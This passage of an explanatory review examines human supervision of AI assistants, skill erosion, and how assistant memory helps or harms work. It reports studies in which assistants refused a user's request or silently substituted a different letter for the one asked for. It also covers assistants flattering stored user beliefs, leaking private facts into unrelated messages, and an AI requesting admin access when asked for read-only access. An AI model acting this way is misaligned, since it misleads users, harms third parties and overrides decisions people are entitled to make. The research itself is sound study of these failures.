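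The developers interviewed adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on a shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues made decisions that depended on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. These interviews show that some people choose where to focus their attention and don't simply run out of it. They can't show how common these habits are, because they covered only 17 people, most from one company.

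Both readings can be true of the same person. The manager might approve the fortieth calendar request without reading it and still study the plan for the interviews closely. The testers' results are stronger evidence because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous and could count the misses. Neither the usage data nor the interviews include a comparable count of missed errors in plans. A fair test would insert known errors into plans, finished work and single requests, and count how many of the errors people catch in each. Until someone runs that test, there is support for the claim that people move their attention to better places, but not for the claim that they catch more errors there.

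Reviewing plans can also miss mistakes made in carrying them out. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch, but a plan to "set up read-only billing access" would have looked fine. Similarly, the manager could approve a sensible plan for rejection letters and the assistant could still send one to the successful applicant.

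A better arrangement would divide the checking. The manager could approve the plan and the wording once, software could compare the name on each letter with the panel's recorded decision, and the assistant could show her only the cases that don't match. She would see three or four exceptions instead of 40 similar letters. Someone would still have to check that the comparison works, which is the problem Bainbridge raised when she asked who notices when an alarm fails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

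### Do people lose the skill they need for checking?

Moving attention to plans and exceptions helps only if the manager can recognise a bad plan. People who use AI might lose this ability, or never acquire it if they are new to the work.

Some experimental evidence suggests that students can do better work with AI while learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 students. AI assistance improved their performance during practice by 48 per cent, but their scores in a later exam without AI were 17 per cent lower.

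This is only indirect evidence about supervision, because the exam tested whether students could solve problems themselves, not whether they could spot errors in an AI's solutions. Recognising a wrong answer is often easier than producing a right one, but a student who can't solve a problem has fewer ways to tell that a fluent solution is wrong. The result is less relevant to the manager, who has years of experience, than to a junior colleague who learns to write grant reports by editing the assistant's drafts.

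A trial with programmers comes closer to supervision at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Those who had used AI did worse afterwards when working unaided, and those who had delegated the work to it did worst. A developer who later reviews AI-written code for that library would need to understand the library.

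The comparison between ways of using AI is much weaker evidence than the overall result, because developers chose whether to delegate and only a few people followed each pattern of use. Those who delegated most may have been less interested in the library or found it harder from the start.

A related difficulty is that finished work may not reveal who has the skill. Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that does not enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. The study was not a randomized experiment, and elite programming contests are unusual, but it suggests that the manager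 could not tell from two good, AI-assisted analyses which of her staff would notice a flawed one.

The best evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI software can help doctors detect polyps, which are growths that may become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

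The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

A newer study in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

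| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they no longer had it, their results were not significantly different from their results before AI, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. Using AI apparently made the doctors neither better nor worse at finding polyps by themselves.

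The Norwegian study weakens the case for loss of skill without ruling it out. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss, although they counted slightly different things.

The Norwegian doctors may also have had less skill to lose, or more chance to regain it. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may not have relied on it much. They then performed over 1,000 examinations without it and could have regained any lost skill. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same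 period.

These studies are more directly relevant to supervision than the experiments with learners. A doctor has to see a polyp without a prompt to catch one that the software has missed, and both studies measured something close to that. But neither tested how often doctors caught the software's misses while it was running, when they might also look less carefully.

The skills people need may be changing. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents reported learning fewer programming languages or learning them more superficially. They also thought they were getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. If they are right, some of their skill has moved to the planning stage along with their attention. But someone can be good at directing an agent and still be unable to tell whether its code is sound. People are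 also bad at recognizing gaps in their own skills, as the developer who released the feature in Go shows.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The manager could similarly write one chapter of each grant report herself, or read two applicants' references before opening the assistant's summaries. This would keep her in practice and let her compare the assistant's version with her own.

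The manager would have to limit this practice to a sample of chapters. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer. If the manager spends four hours drafting a chapter and another hour comparing it with the assistant's draft, she has spent an hour more than she would have without the assistant, and she can make up that time only by delegating enough of the other chapters.

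## What does memory across sessions add to the work?

A manager who delegates more chapters also has to brief the assistant on more chapters. If the assistant already knows the funder's template, the budget codes and last month's decisions, the manager should have less to explain. The first step of the designers' claim depends largely on this reduction. Two theories about people, both older than chat assistants, explain why a shared history might make less briefing necessary.

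### Why a shared history should help

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, described conversation as joint work in which two people carry on until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Whatever they establish becomes part of their common ground, so neither has to say it again. Establishing it takes effort, because one person has to compose the message, the other has to take it in, and both have to repair any misunderstanding.

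A shared history spreads that effort over many conversations. A colleague who attended the March meeting will understand "Use the March table", while a newcomer would need a paragraph on which table it was, why the team chose it and what has changed since.

For a manager and her assistant to have common ground, the assistant has to store what she said, she has to know what it has kept, and the two of them have to agree on what they settled. People, the subject of *Grounding in Communication*, notice when a suggestion gets no answer, but assistants may not. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after they had processed past conversations, some of which contained proposals the user had never acknowledged. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the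 user 86 to 100 per cent of the time.

Suppose the assistant suggests cutting the evaluation chapter to two pages, and the manager moves on without replying. A month later, the assistant writes a two-page chapter because it recorded its suggestion as an agreement. The manager would have to find that note before she could correct it.

The other theory is transactive memory, which Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel (1985) described in *Cognitive Interdependence in Close Relationships*. Partners divide up what they remember and know who knows what. One partner in a couple might remember the birthdays and the other where the passports are. Neither has to learn everything, because each knows when to ask the other.

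An assistant easily meets some of the conditions for transactive memory. It can hold details that the manager doesn't and give them to her whenever she asks. But she may have a poor idea of what it holds. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of how developers and coding agents manage memory together, reports that among providers of the major agents examined, only Kimi published a specific limit on its agent's memory capacity. The assistant also has a poor idea of what only she knows. If the statistician told her something in the corridor, the assistant has no reason to ask about it.

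Keeping track of who knows what takes work. In the *MemoSync* study, developers completed two projects over two sessions each, and after each session they separately rated the workload of monitoring the agent's memory and of controlling it. The manager should subtract any time she spends reading and correcting the assistant's notes from the time she saves on briefings.

### How an assistant's memory works

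In most systems the language model itself doesn't change between sessions. A program around it saves some text and puts part of that text into a later prompt. (Other systems adjust the model's own parameters, which makes a single memory much harder to find, correct or delete.)

Suppose the funder's programme officer tells the manager in May to show £6,000 from a cancelled workshop as unspent. In June the officer changes her mind and lets the manager move the money to travel. The manager mentions each decision to the assistant and in July asks it to fill in the budget table.

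1. Select. After the May session, a model reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. It should keep the decision about the £6,000 and drop the three table layouts that the manager rejected. Some choices are harder, because users state few of their preferences outright. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, note that agents therefore often infer preferences from behaviour.
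2. Store. The model writes a record, ideally with a date, a source and a scope, such as "Workshop money, £6,000: show as unspent. Programme officer, 12 May. Grant report only." Microsoft's *Memora*, a memory system for AI agents, gives each record a label of six to eight words and keeps the full detail underneath.
3. Update. After the June session, the May record should change. Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, describe a telephone agent that does this in stages after every call. A model rewrites memories that need updating, deletes any that are obsolete or contradicted, adds new ones, and discards sensitive items such as passwords. If the manager's assistant only adds the June decision, it will hold two records that contradict each other.
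4. Retrieve. In July the manager writes "fill in the budget table", which doesn't mention a workshop. A search for records with similar wording could miss the decision. Memora tries to avoid this by attaching extra tags to each record and letting the search move from one record to related ones.
5. Insert. The program puts the records it has found into the prompt, beside the request and the template. The model still has to notice that the £6,000 belongs in the travel row.

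A decision has to survive all five steps. If each step independently works 95 per cent of the time, the whole process works only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time.

When the July table shows the money as unspent, the manager can't tell which step failed. The assistant might have ignored the June conversation, stored it without removing the May record, or retrieved only the May record. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a technical report on memory for personal assistants, recommends keeping a trace of each step because the accuracy of the final answer rarely shows where the evidence was lost. A memory can also fall out of use without being deleted, because newer records may outrank it in every search as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting".

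### Remembering the person and remembering the procedure

Personal memory includes facts about the manager, such as that she wants the budget before the narrative or can't take calls on Thursdays. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do a task, such as exporting the accounts by cost code, removing the tax and checking the total against the payroll file.

Many requests require knowing both the usual procedure and the current situation. When a manager writes "send the panel the draft", the assistant has to know that drafts go into a shared folder with a link sent by email, and that one panel member is on leave and her deputy is reading for her. An assistant that knew only the procedure would send the link to the absent member instead of her deputy.

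*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark of requests that leave out a fact or procedure the user stated once before. Its test set follows 20 invented users through 25 sessions each, in 20 kinds of application, such as travel, shopping and finance. Of the 360 tasks that require the assistant to do something, 303 need memory of both facts and procedures.

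One system that stored the two kinds of memory separately had a completion score of 84.6 per cent on tasks that needed only one kind and 77.9 per cent on tasks that needed both. Across the methods tested, the share of failures that involved the links between memories rose from 59.8 per cent in early sessions to 72.9 per cent in late ones. That share could rise even if the number of failures didn't, but the increase fits the researchers' explanation that an assistant can write each memory correctly and lose the connection between them as more accumulate. The manager's assistant might keep both the June decision and the instructions for the budget table, and not apply one to the other.

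### Does better recall mean better work?

The best-known tests of assistants' memory use questions and answers. LoCoMo tests recall of conversations that average 600 turns. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past sessions, in histories of about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Neither requires the assistant to use what it recalls to do any work.

Microsoft reports that Memora scored 86.3 per cent on LoCoMo, as graded by an AI judge, and 87.4 per cent on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, a model that reread the whole conversation each time scored 82.5 per cent. Memora's advantage in accuracy was fairly small, but it used up to 98 per cent fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens lowers computing costs, but it is little evidence that Memora saves the manager time.

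An assistant could correctly answer "what did we decide about the workshop money?" and still put the money in the wrong row when asked for a table. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four conditions for a memory to be worth having: the system preserves it, can retrieve it, uses it, and does better as a result. Recall tests mostly cover the first two.

The results from Qin and colleagues show how far recall and action can diverge. They report how many sessions each system completed successfully, with separate figures for answering questions from memory, operating applications and producing files:

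| System | Answering questions | Operating applications | Producing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oracle" with the correct memories | 99.3% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Long context (history kept in the prompt) | 30.7% | 21.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Code's own memory | 15.7% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Hermes's own memory | 10.7% | 26.3% | 23.2% |

The oracle had almost perfect recall but still failed in about one application session in six. Hermes answered only a third as many question sessions correctly as the long-context system, yet completed more of the application sessions. A manager choosing between these two on recall alone would pick the long-context system, which was better at producing files but worse at operating applications.

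The table also suggests that memory matters a great deal for these tasks, since supplying the correct memories raised success in the applications from around a quarter to over four-fifths. But the researchers wrote the requests so that they couldn't be completed properly without the missing details, whereas a real user who got a poor result would explain again. Qin and colleagues also trained their own memory system, which completed only 40.8 per cent of all sessions, compared with 20.6 per cent for Claude Code's memory.

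A test closer to the manager's situation would measure how well the assistant resumes a real project after an interruption. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025) proposes one for biomedical research, in which a scientist returns to a heart study after a week at a conference. The evaluator would check whether the agent remembers the budget limits and key decisions, no longer relies on superseded analyses, and can continue without a full briefing.

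### What do people gain from an agent that remembers them?

Studies of people who talk to the same agent for weeks mostly measure the relationship, not the work. In an early example, *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005), people talked daily for a month to an animated exercise adviser called Laura. Users liked, respected and trusted a version with relationship-building skills more than one that kept to the task, and were keener to continue with it. Those skills included small talk and empathy, so the experiment can't show what memory contributed by itself.

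CareCall is a South Korean telephone service whose chatbot calls socially isolated people every week to ask how they are. Public officials follow up when a call suggests a problem. The first version had no memory of earlier calls. A later one kept short notes on health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visited, and used them in the next call. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the version without it, using a total of 1,252 calls from the participants' first ten weeks.

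| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details about a health problem | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Details about medical care | 31.8% | 13.5% |
| Appreciation of the chatbot | 87.7% | 49.9% |
| Details about physical activity | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Average length of call | 88 seconds | 75 seconds |

(The percentages are the number of times each appeared, relative to the number of calls.)

People told the chatbot more about their health when it could ask about something they had mentioned before, such as leg pain. They said less about physical activity, perhaps because calls had a limited number of turns and health took up more of them. A designer's choice of what the chatbot remembers therefore also affects what people talk about.

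Several differences between the groups make the effect of memory uncertain. Jo and colleagues did not assign people at random, and the groups lived in different municipalities. The calls without memory took place in spring 2022, and those with memory ran from September to December, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The researchers also excluded 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot never brought up a memory with them. Those people may have been less talkative, and the same filter could not be applied to the group without memory.

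Even if memory caused all of the extra disclosure, the study does not show that anyone's health improved. More detail might help officials notice a problem sooner, but the researchers did not measure whether it did. Not everyone liked the chatbot's memory. It kept asking an 86-year-old woman about back pain she had already said would not get better. One man avoided mentioning his blood pressure medication because he did not want the chatbot to remember it.

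Sanz Ausin and colleagues studied a telephone agent that calls American patients with long-term illnesses. In 4,415 calls, each memory the agent used was associated with about two and a half more minutes of conversation, but not with higher satisfaction. Only 250 calls used any memories, so the study had little power to detect a difference in satisfaction. The link with call length may exist because longer calls gave the agent more chances to use memories. One check on this explanation can't rule it out, because the reported confidence interval (3.14 to 5.73 minutes) does not contain the estimate (1.83 minutes). The company that makes the agent funded the study and employs eight of its nine authors.

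Sanz Ausin and colleagues count longer calls as greater engagement, but two and a half more minutes of conversation would be a drawback for a manager who wants a budget table.

A two-week trial hints that people need fewer words with an agent that remembers them. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion that remembered earlier conversations. Over 1,093 sessions, users' messages became shorter and their ratings of its helpfulness rose. Common ground would predict this, but users may also have written less because they were tired of it. Some complained that the companion forgot their corrections, which would force them to establish the same ground twice.

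### The same assistant with and without memory

A direct test of what memory adds is to give the same assistant the same tasks with and without its memory of earlier sessions. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) ran such a test at Apple with an agent that builds dashboards and reports from data. They compared the agent with no memory, with the full transcript of the previous session, and with selected memory. The selected memory held the user's requirements, a summary of the data, the available tools, the rules for the output and the finished dashboard, but not the agent's reasoning or failed attempts.

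One experiment used 24 recurring tasks based on requests from the company's own staff. Another used four public datasets, with three runs of each.

| | No memory | Full transcript | Selected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tasks completed | 19 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| User's messages per company task | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Average time per company task | 285 seconds | 310 seconds | 68 seconds |
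| Public-data tasks completed | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per public-data task | 130 seconds | 99 seconds | 140 seconds |

In the company-task experiment, the user of the agent without memory restated the requirements, and the agent usually succeeded. Memory mainly saved the user from repeating herself, cutting her messages by about two-thirds. The differences in completed tasks were too small to rule out chance. In the public-data experiment, nobody repeated the requirements. One was a background colour mentioned only in the first session, which the agent without memory had no way to know. This experiment shows that memory can carry a requirement forward, but the score of 0 out of 12 overstates what a user would lose without it, because a user who saw the wrong colour would say so.

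Much of the time saved on company tasks came from reusing finished work. In 18 of the 24 tasks with selected memory, the software put new data into the old dashboard without calling the AI model, much as a spreadsheet recalculates when someone pastes in new figures. When the agent had to produce the dashboard again, as in the public-data experiment, selected memory was slightly slower than no memory. Pedada and colleagues also had 12 engineers and analysts try the system, and with memory they produced a recurring report in 12 seconds instead of 165, but through the same shortcut. This shortcut would help the manager with a monthly budget table that keeps its columns, but would help much less with a new chapter.

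Keeping the full transcript was no better than keeping selected memories. The researchers observed that an agent with the full transcript often repeated its earlier solution instead of responding to the new request, but they did not measure this systematically. Old or misplaced memories can also do other harm, especially when they come from a different workstream. The one company task that failed with selected memory required the agent to combine two files. Its memory described each file but not how they were related, a gap much like the missing links in PraxisMemBench.

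The researchers wrote the tasks and scoring rules, though two colleagues from outside the project scored the company tasks. The researchers ran each company task only once per condition. They acknowledge that they did not test a handwritten file of instructions, so the manager can't tell whether the assistant's memory works better than pasting in a page of her own notes.

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which 19 people solved one problem in each of three sessions, with and without memory. The researchers gave participants preferences about how the agent should behave and asked them to hold it to those preferences. The table shows the median number of turns in a conversation, for people who worked only on coding problems and for people who worked on a mixture:

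| | First session, with memory | First session, without | Third session, with memory | Third session, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Mixed problems | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The coding results suggest that memory helped, because the agents started level and a gap opened in later sessions. On mixed problems, the agent with memory already needed two fewer turns in the first session, when it had nothing to remember, so about half of its four-turn advantage in the third session may have another cause. The study lists use across different domains as a remaining difficulty, which matters for someone who moves between a grant report and a hiring round. Participants also had to correct any agent that broke their assigned preferences, so an agent that remembered those preferences was bound to need fewer turns. People who care less about such preferences would save fewer turns.

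Both comparisons found less re-briefing, but neither followed a piece of work over months or measured the time people spent maintaining the memory. If the averages from Apple's company tasks applied to the manager, memory would save her 217 seconds per recurring task, some of which she would have spent waiting rather than typing. If she spent 15 minutes a month reading and correcting the assistant's notes, she would need at least five such tasks a month to save time overall. For a chapter whose background takes half an hour to explain, avoiding one explanation would save more than those 15 minutes, provided that the notes were right.

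## What goes wrong when one memory serves several workstreams?

A note can be accurate and still do harm if the assistant uses it for the wrong piece of work. The research manager's assistant holds notes on a grant report, a hiring round and a dataset, and many current assistants add everything they have stored about a user to each new conversation. The more notes it holds, the more chances it has to make the following mistakes:

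- Cross-domain leakage: a remembered fact from one part of a person's life or work wrongly shapes an answer in another. An applicant tells the manager that she is recovering from surgery, and the assistant's draft for the funder explains that the post is vacant because the preferred candidate is unwell.
- Memory-induced sycophancy: the assistant sides with a belief it has stored about the user when the question calls for an independent answer. The manager once called the faulty instrument useless. When she later asks whether its readings change the results, the assistant plays down the difference.
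- Outdated memory: the assistant acts on a fact that used to be true. It schedules interviews around a report deadline that the funder has since moved.

It is sometimes right to carry a fact from one domain to another. *Memadapter* (2026) reprints a leakage benchmark's scoring instructions, which allow a memory from another domain if the answer needs it or is materially better with it. By that test, the assistant should use the new deadline in the hiring round but leave the applicant's surgery out of the grant report.

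### How often do models misuse memories?

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each of which paired a request with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 samples the risk was leakage, in 200 it was sycophancy, and in the other 100 the model needed the memories to answer well. People checked every sample for realism, and an AI judge scored the answers. The median failure rate was 53 per cent for leakage and 97 per cent for sycophancy. In the last 100 samples, the median model ignored some or all of the useful memories 16.5 per cent of the time.

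The models differed widely, as these six show:

| Model | Leakage, one attempt | Leakage, three attempts | Sycophancy, three attempts | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76% | 91% | 100% | 12% |

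A model may leak little because it makes little use of its memories, as GPT-4o's last column suggests. But Claude Opus 4.5 leaked less than most models while missing almost no useful memories.

The researchers searched for samples that provoke failure, so a user would not see these rates in ordinary use. One model wrote candidate samples, and a search program kept reworking those that made three other models fail. The researchers then tested the best candidates on further models. Of the 875 leakage samples from the search, only 204 remained after this test, the removal of near-duplicates and the human check.

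The counting rule raised the rates further. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy sample three times, and a sample counted as a failure if any answer failed. The median failure rates for a single attempt work out at 28 per cent for leakage and 87 per cent for sycophancy. The judge was also stricter than a person who rescored 52 leakage answers and accepted 8 of the 25 that the judge had marked as failures.

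Pulipaka and colleagues think their sycophancy samples come close to the risk in real use, which is hard to accept because those samples came from the same kind of search. Still, memory clearly made sycophancy worse. When five models got the same requests without memories, their average failure rate was about 30 per cent.

Two of the patterns behind the leaks could easily occur at work. In one, a phrase in the request matches a phrase in an unrelated memory. For example, a question about cost recovery in the grant might bring up an applicant's recovery from surgery. In the other, the model applies the user's traits to somebody else, so an assistant that knows the manager hates commuting might mark down an applicant who lives two hours away.

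PersistBench measures leakage between parts of a life, such as health, money, romance and work, rather than between workstreams. Most of the manager's notes would fall under work. It also tested chat answers, not agents that use tools. Only the manager sees a stray fact in a chat answer, but an agent might email it to the funder.

Results for newer models are scarce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports benchmark results for seven models. With memories in an ordinary list, average failure rates were 56.2 per cent for leakage and 96.5 per cent for sycophancy. But five of the seven models had been in the original study, and the newest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these averages don't show whether later models have improved.

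### Who may know what?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from, so the same fact can be fine in one message and a breach in another. An applicant who mentions her surgery when she asks for a ground-floor interview room expects whoever arranges the interview to use that information, but she doesn't expect the funder to read about it.

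Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built a test from this theory in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with about 147 remembered facts each, and gave models tasks such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. A typical task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

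Completeness was the average share of necessary facts that a model included. The violation rate was stricter, counting every fact that the model revealed at least once in a task where it was inappropriate. With five answers per task, violations ranged from 15 per cent of facts for GPT-4o to 69 per cent for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also had the lowest completeness, at 44 per cent, and no model's completeness exceeded 59 per cent. The leaked facts included a divorce case number in a message to a human resources office and a suspended nursing licence in a message to a landlord.

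Even when leaks are rare, the risk grows with the number of messages. If a fact has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking into any one message where it doesn't belong, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent after 40 such messages and 63 per cent after 200. In the experiment, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1 per cent of facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. When it did each of the 40 tasks five times, the figure rose to 25.1 per cent.

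Models were better at finding the right subject than at choosing details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82 per cent of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14 per cent of those it didn't need. This is closer to the manager's problem than a leak from romance into work, because her workstreams are closely related. For example, the salary the panel has agreed for the new post is relevant to the grant's staff budget, but an applicant's current salary is not.

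GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to its memory and held the number of necessary ones constant, while its completeness stayed the same. Stricter instructions reduced violations only by making the model leave out necessary facts too. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that training a model to be more helpful can also lead it to overshare, for example by disclosing an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

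Preferences, like facts, can end up in the wrong message. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark of messages to third parties, found that the models that followed users' preferences most closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong. For example, an assistant might send a rejected applicant the kind of blunt, one-line email that the manager likes but the applicant probably would not.

CIMemories also has weaknesses. GPT-5 both supplied the labels and was one of the models tested, and the prompt instructed models to consider the memories when they wrote, which may have encouraged oversharing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none used tools. By contrast, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) let Gemini send emails, and these revealed 59 of an invented user's 83 personal facts at least once. The paper links this test to hostile text planted in an email or web page, so it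 is better evidence of what an attacker could extract than of what Gemini would reveal in routine correspondence.

### When an old intention overrides a new instruction

Some memories go out of date over time, faster in some workstreams than in others. If 10 per cent of the notes on the hiring round and 1 per cent of those on the grant went out of date each week, about 34 per cent of the hiring notes and 4 per cent of the grant notes would be wrong after four weeks. Rechecking every note once a month would be too late for the hiring notes and would waste the manager's time on the grant notes.

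An assistant can receive a new instruction and still act on the user's old intention. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in. The assistant lets its accumulated understanding of the user override a current instruction, although the user never authorised it to intervene. This differs from sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user believes now.

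Whether users welcome being held to what they said earlier depends on whether they authorised the assistant to do it. In one of 118 public reports that Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code, and was delighted when it later kept to that rule. The collection can't show how common lock-in is, because Yang searched specifically for such complaints.

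In a controlled version, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason and asked for a letter, such as one offering Alex the job back. The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. The five models that Yang retested without the earlier conversation wrote every letter. The earlier conversation therefore caused the resistance, but some of that resistance may have been reasonable, since a good colleague would also ask questions if a manager argued against a candidate for weeks and then asked for an offer letter without explanation.

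Changes inside the letter are harder to defend. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly added apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 supplied one that announced a pause or delay instead.

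Yang then tested what such responses do to people, in an experiment with 360 adults and a scripted assistant. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and wrote a letter with the assistant to win over other investors. After the main backer pulled out most of its money, they all chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways:

| Assistant's response | Sent a letter | Sent a cancellation |
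|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Reopened the decision and cited the participant's earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Reopened the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly opposed the decision and cited their history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Silently wrote a letter suspending the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

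When the assistant openly resisted, many people sent nothing, but everyone who did send a letter sent the one they had requested. Silent substitution hardly affected how many people sent a letter, but three-quarters of participants in that group sent the wrong one. Their ratings of how likely the assistant was to have questioned their decision were no higher than those of people whose assistant had obeyed.

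The experiment probably overstates how easily substitution would work on someone who had made a firm decision. Even in the group that got the right letter, 43 per cent said afterwards that they would rather suspend than cancel. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said they finally wanted to suspend and 11 still wanted to cancel. Yang can't tell whether the letter changed the minds of the 34. Participants also couldn't edit the letter directly and had little to lose.

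All of this history came from a single conversation or a scripted scenario, so lock-in across sessions has not been tested. If it carries over, the manager would be most at risk in the workstream she watches least. She would notice if the assistant refused to write to an applicant, but she could easily miss a letter telling him the panel was still deciding. Yang recommends that the assistant announce any material change separately from the letter and get explicit approval for it.

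### Would better-organised memory help?

The cheapest remedy is to sort the notes. Hannoon and colleagues kept every memory in the prompt but grouped them under headings such as health, finance and employment. Eleven fixed headings cut leakage by 5.7 percentage points on average. Letting a model add headings of its own cut it by 8.8 points, and a version with subheadings by 4.2. A stricter alternative is to filter the notes, so that the model sees only those that seem relevant to the request. Both teams tried this:

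| Study and method | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannoon and colleagues: plain list | 56.2% | 96.5% | 23.3% |
| Headings, with new ones allowed | About 47% | About 95% | 20.7% |
| Filter by similarity to the request | 24.4% | Not stated | 71.3% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: no filter | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Strict filter by similarity | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Another model picks the memories | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

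The strict filter eliminated leakage by removing nearly all the useful memories. Headings helped a little without losing useful memories, but leakage remained common and sycophancy barely changed. The gain from headings is also small compared with the differences between the two studies. Given a plain list, GLM-4.7 leaked in 47 per cent of samples in one study and 58.5 per cent in the other.

Fixed headings would not help the manager much, because most of her notes on all three workstreams would go under "employment". A heading for each workstream might work better, though neither team tested that. Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting failed when a memory belonged in several places. An applicant's request to avoid Thursdays because of hospital treatment, for example, concerns health, scheduling and employment.

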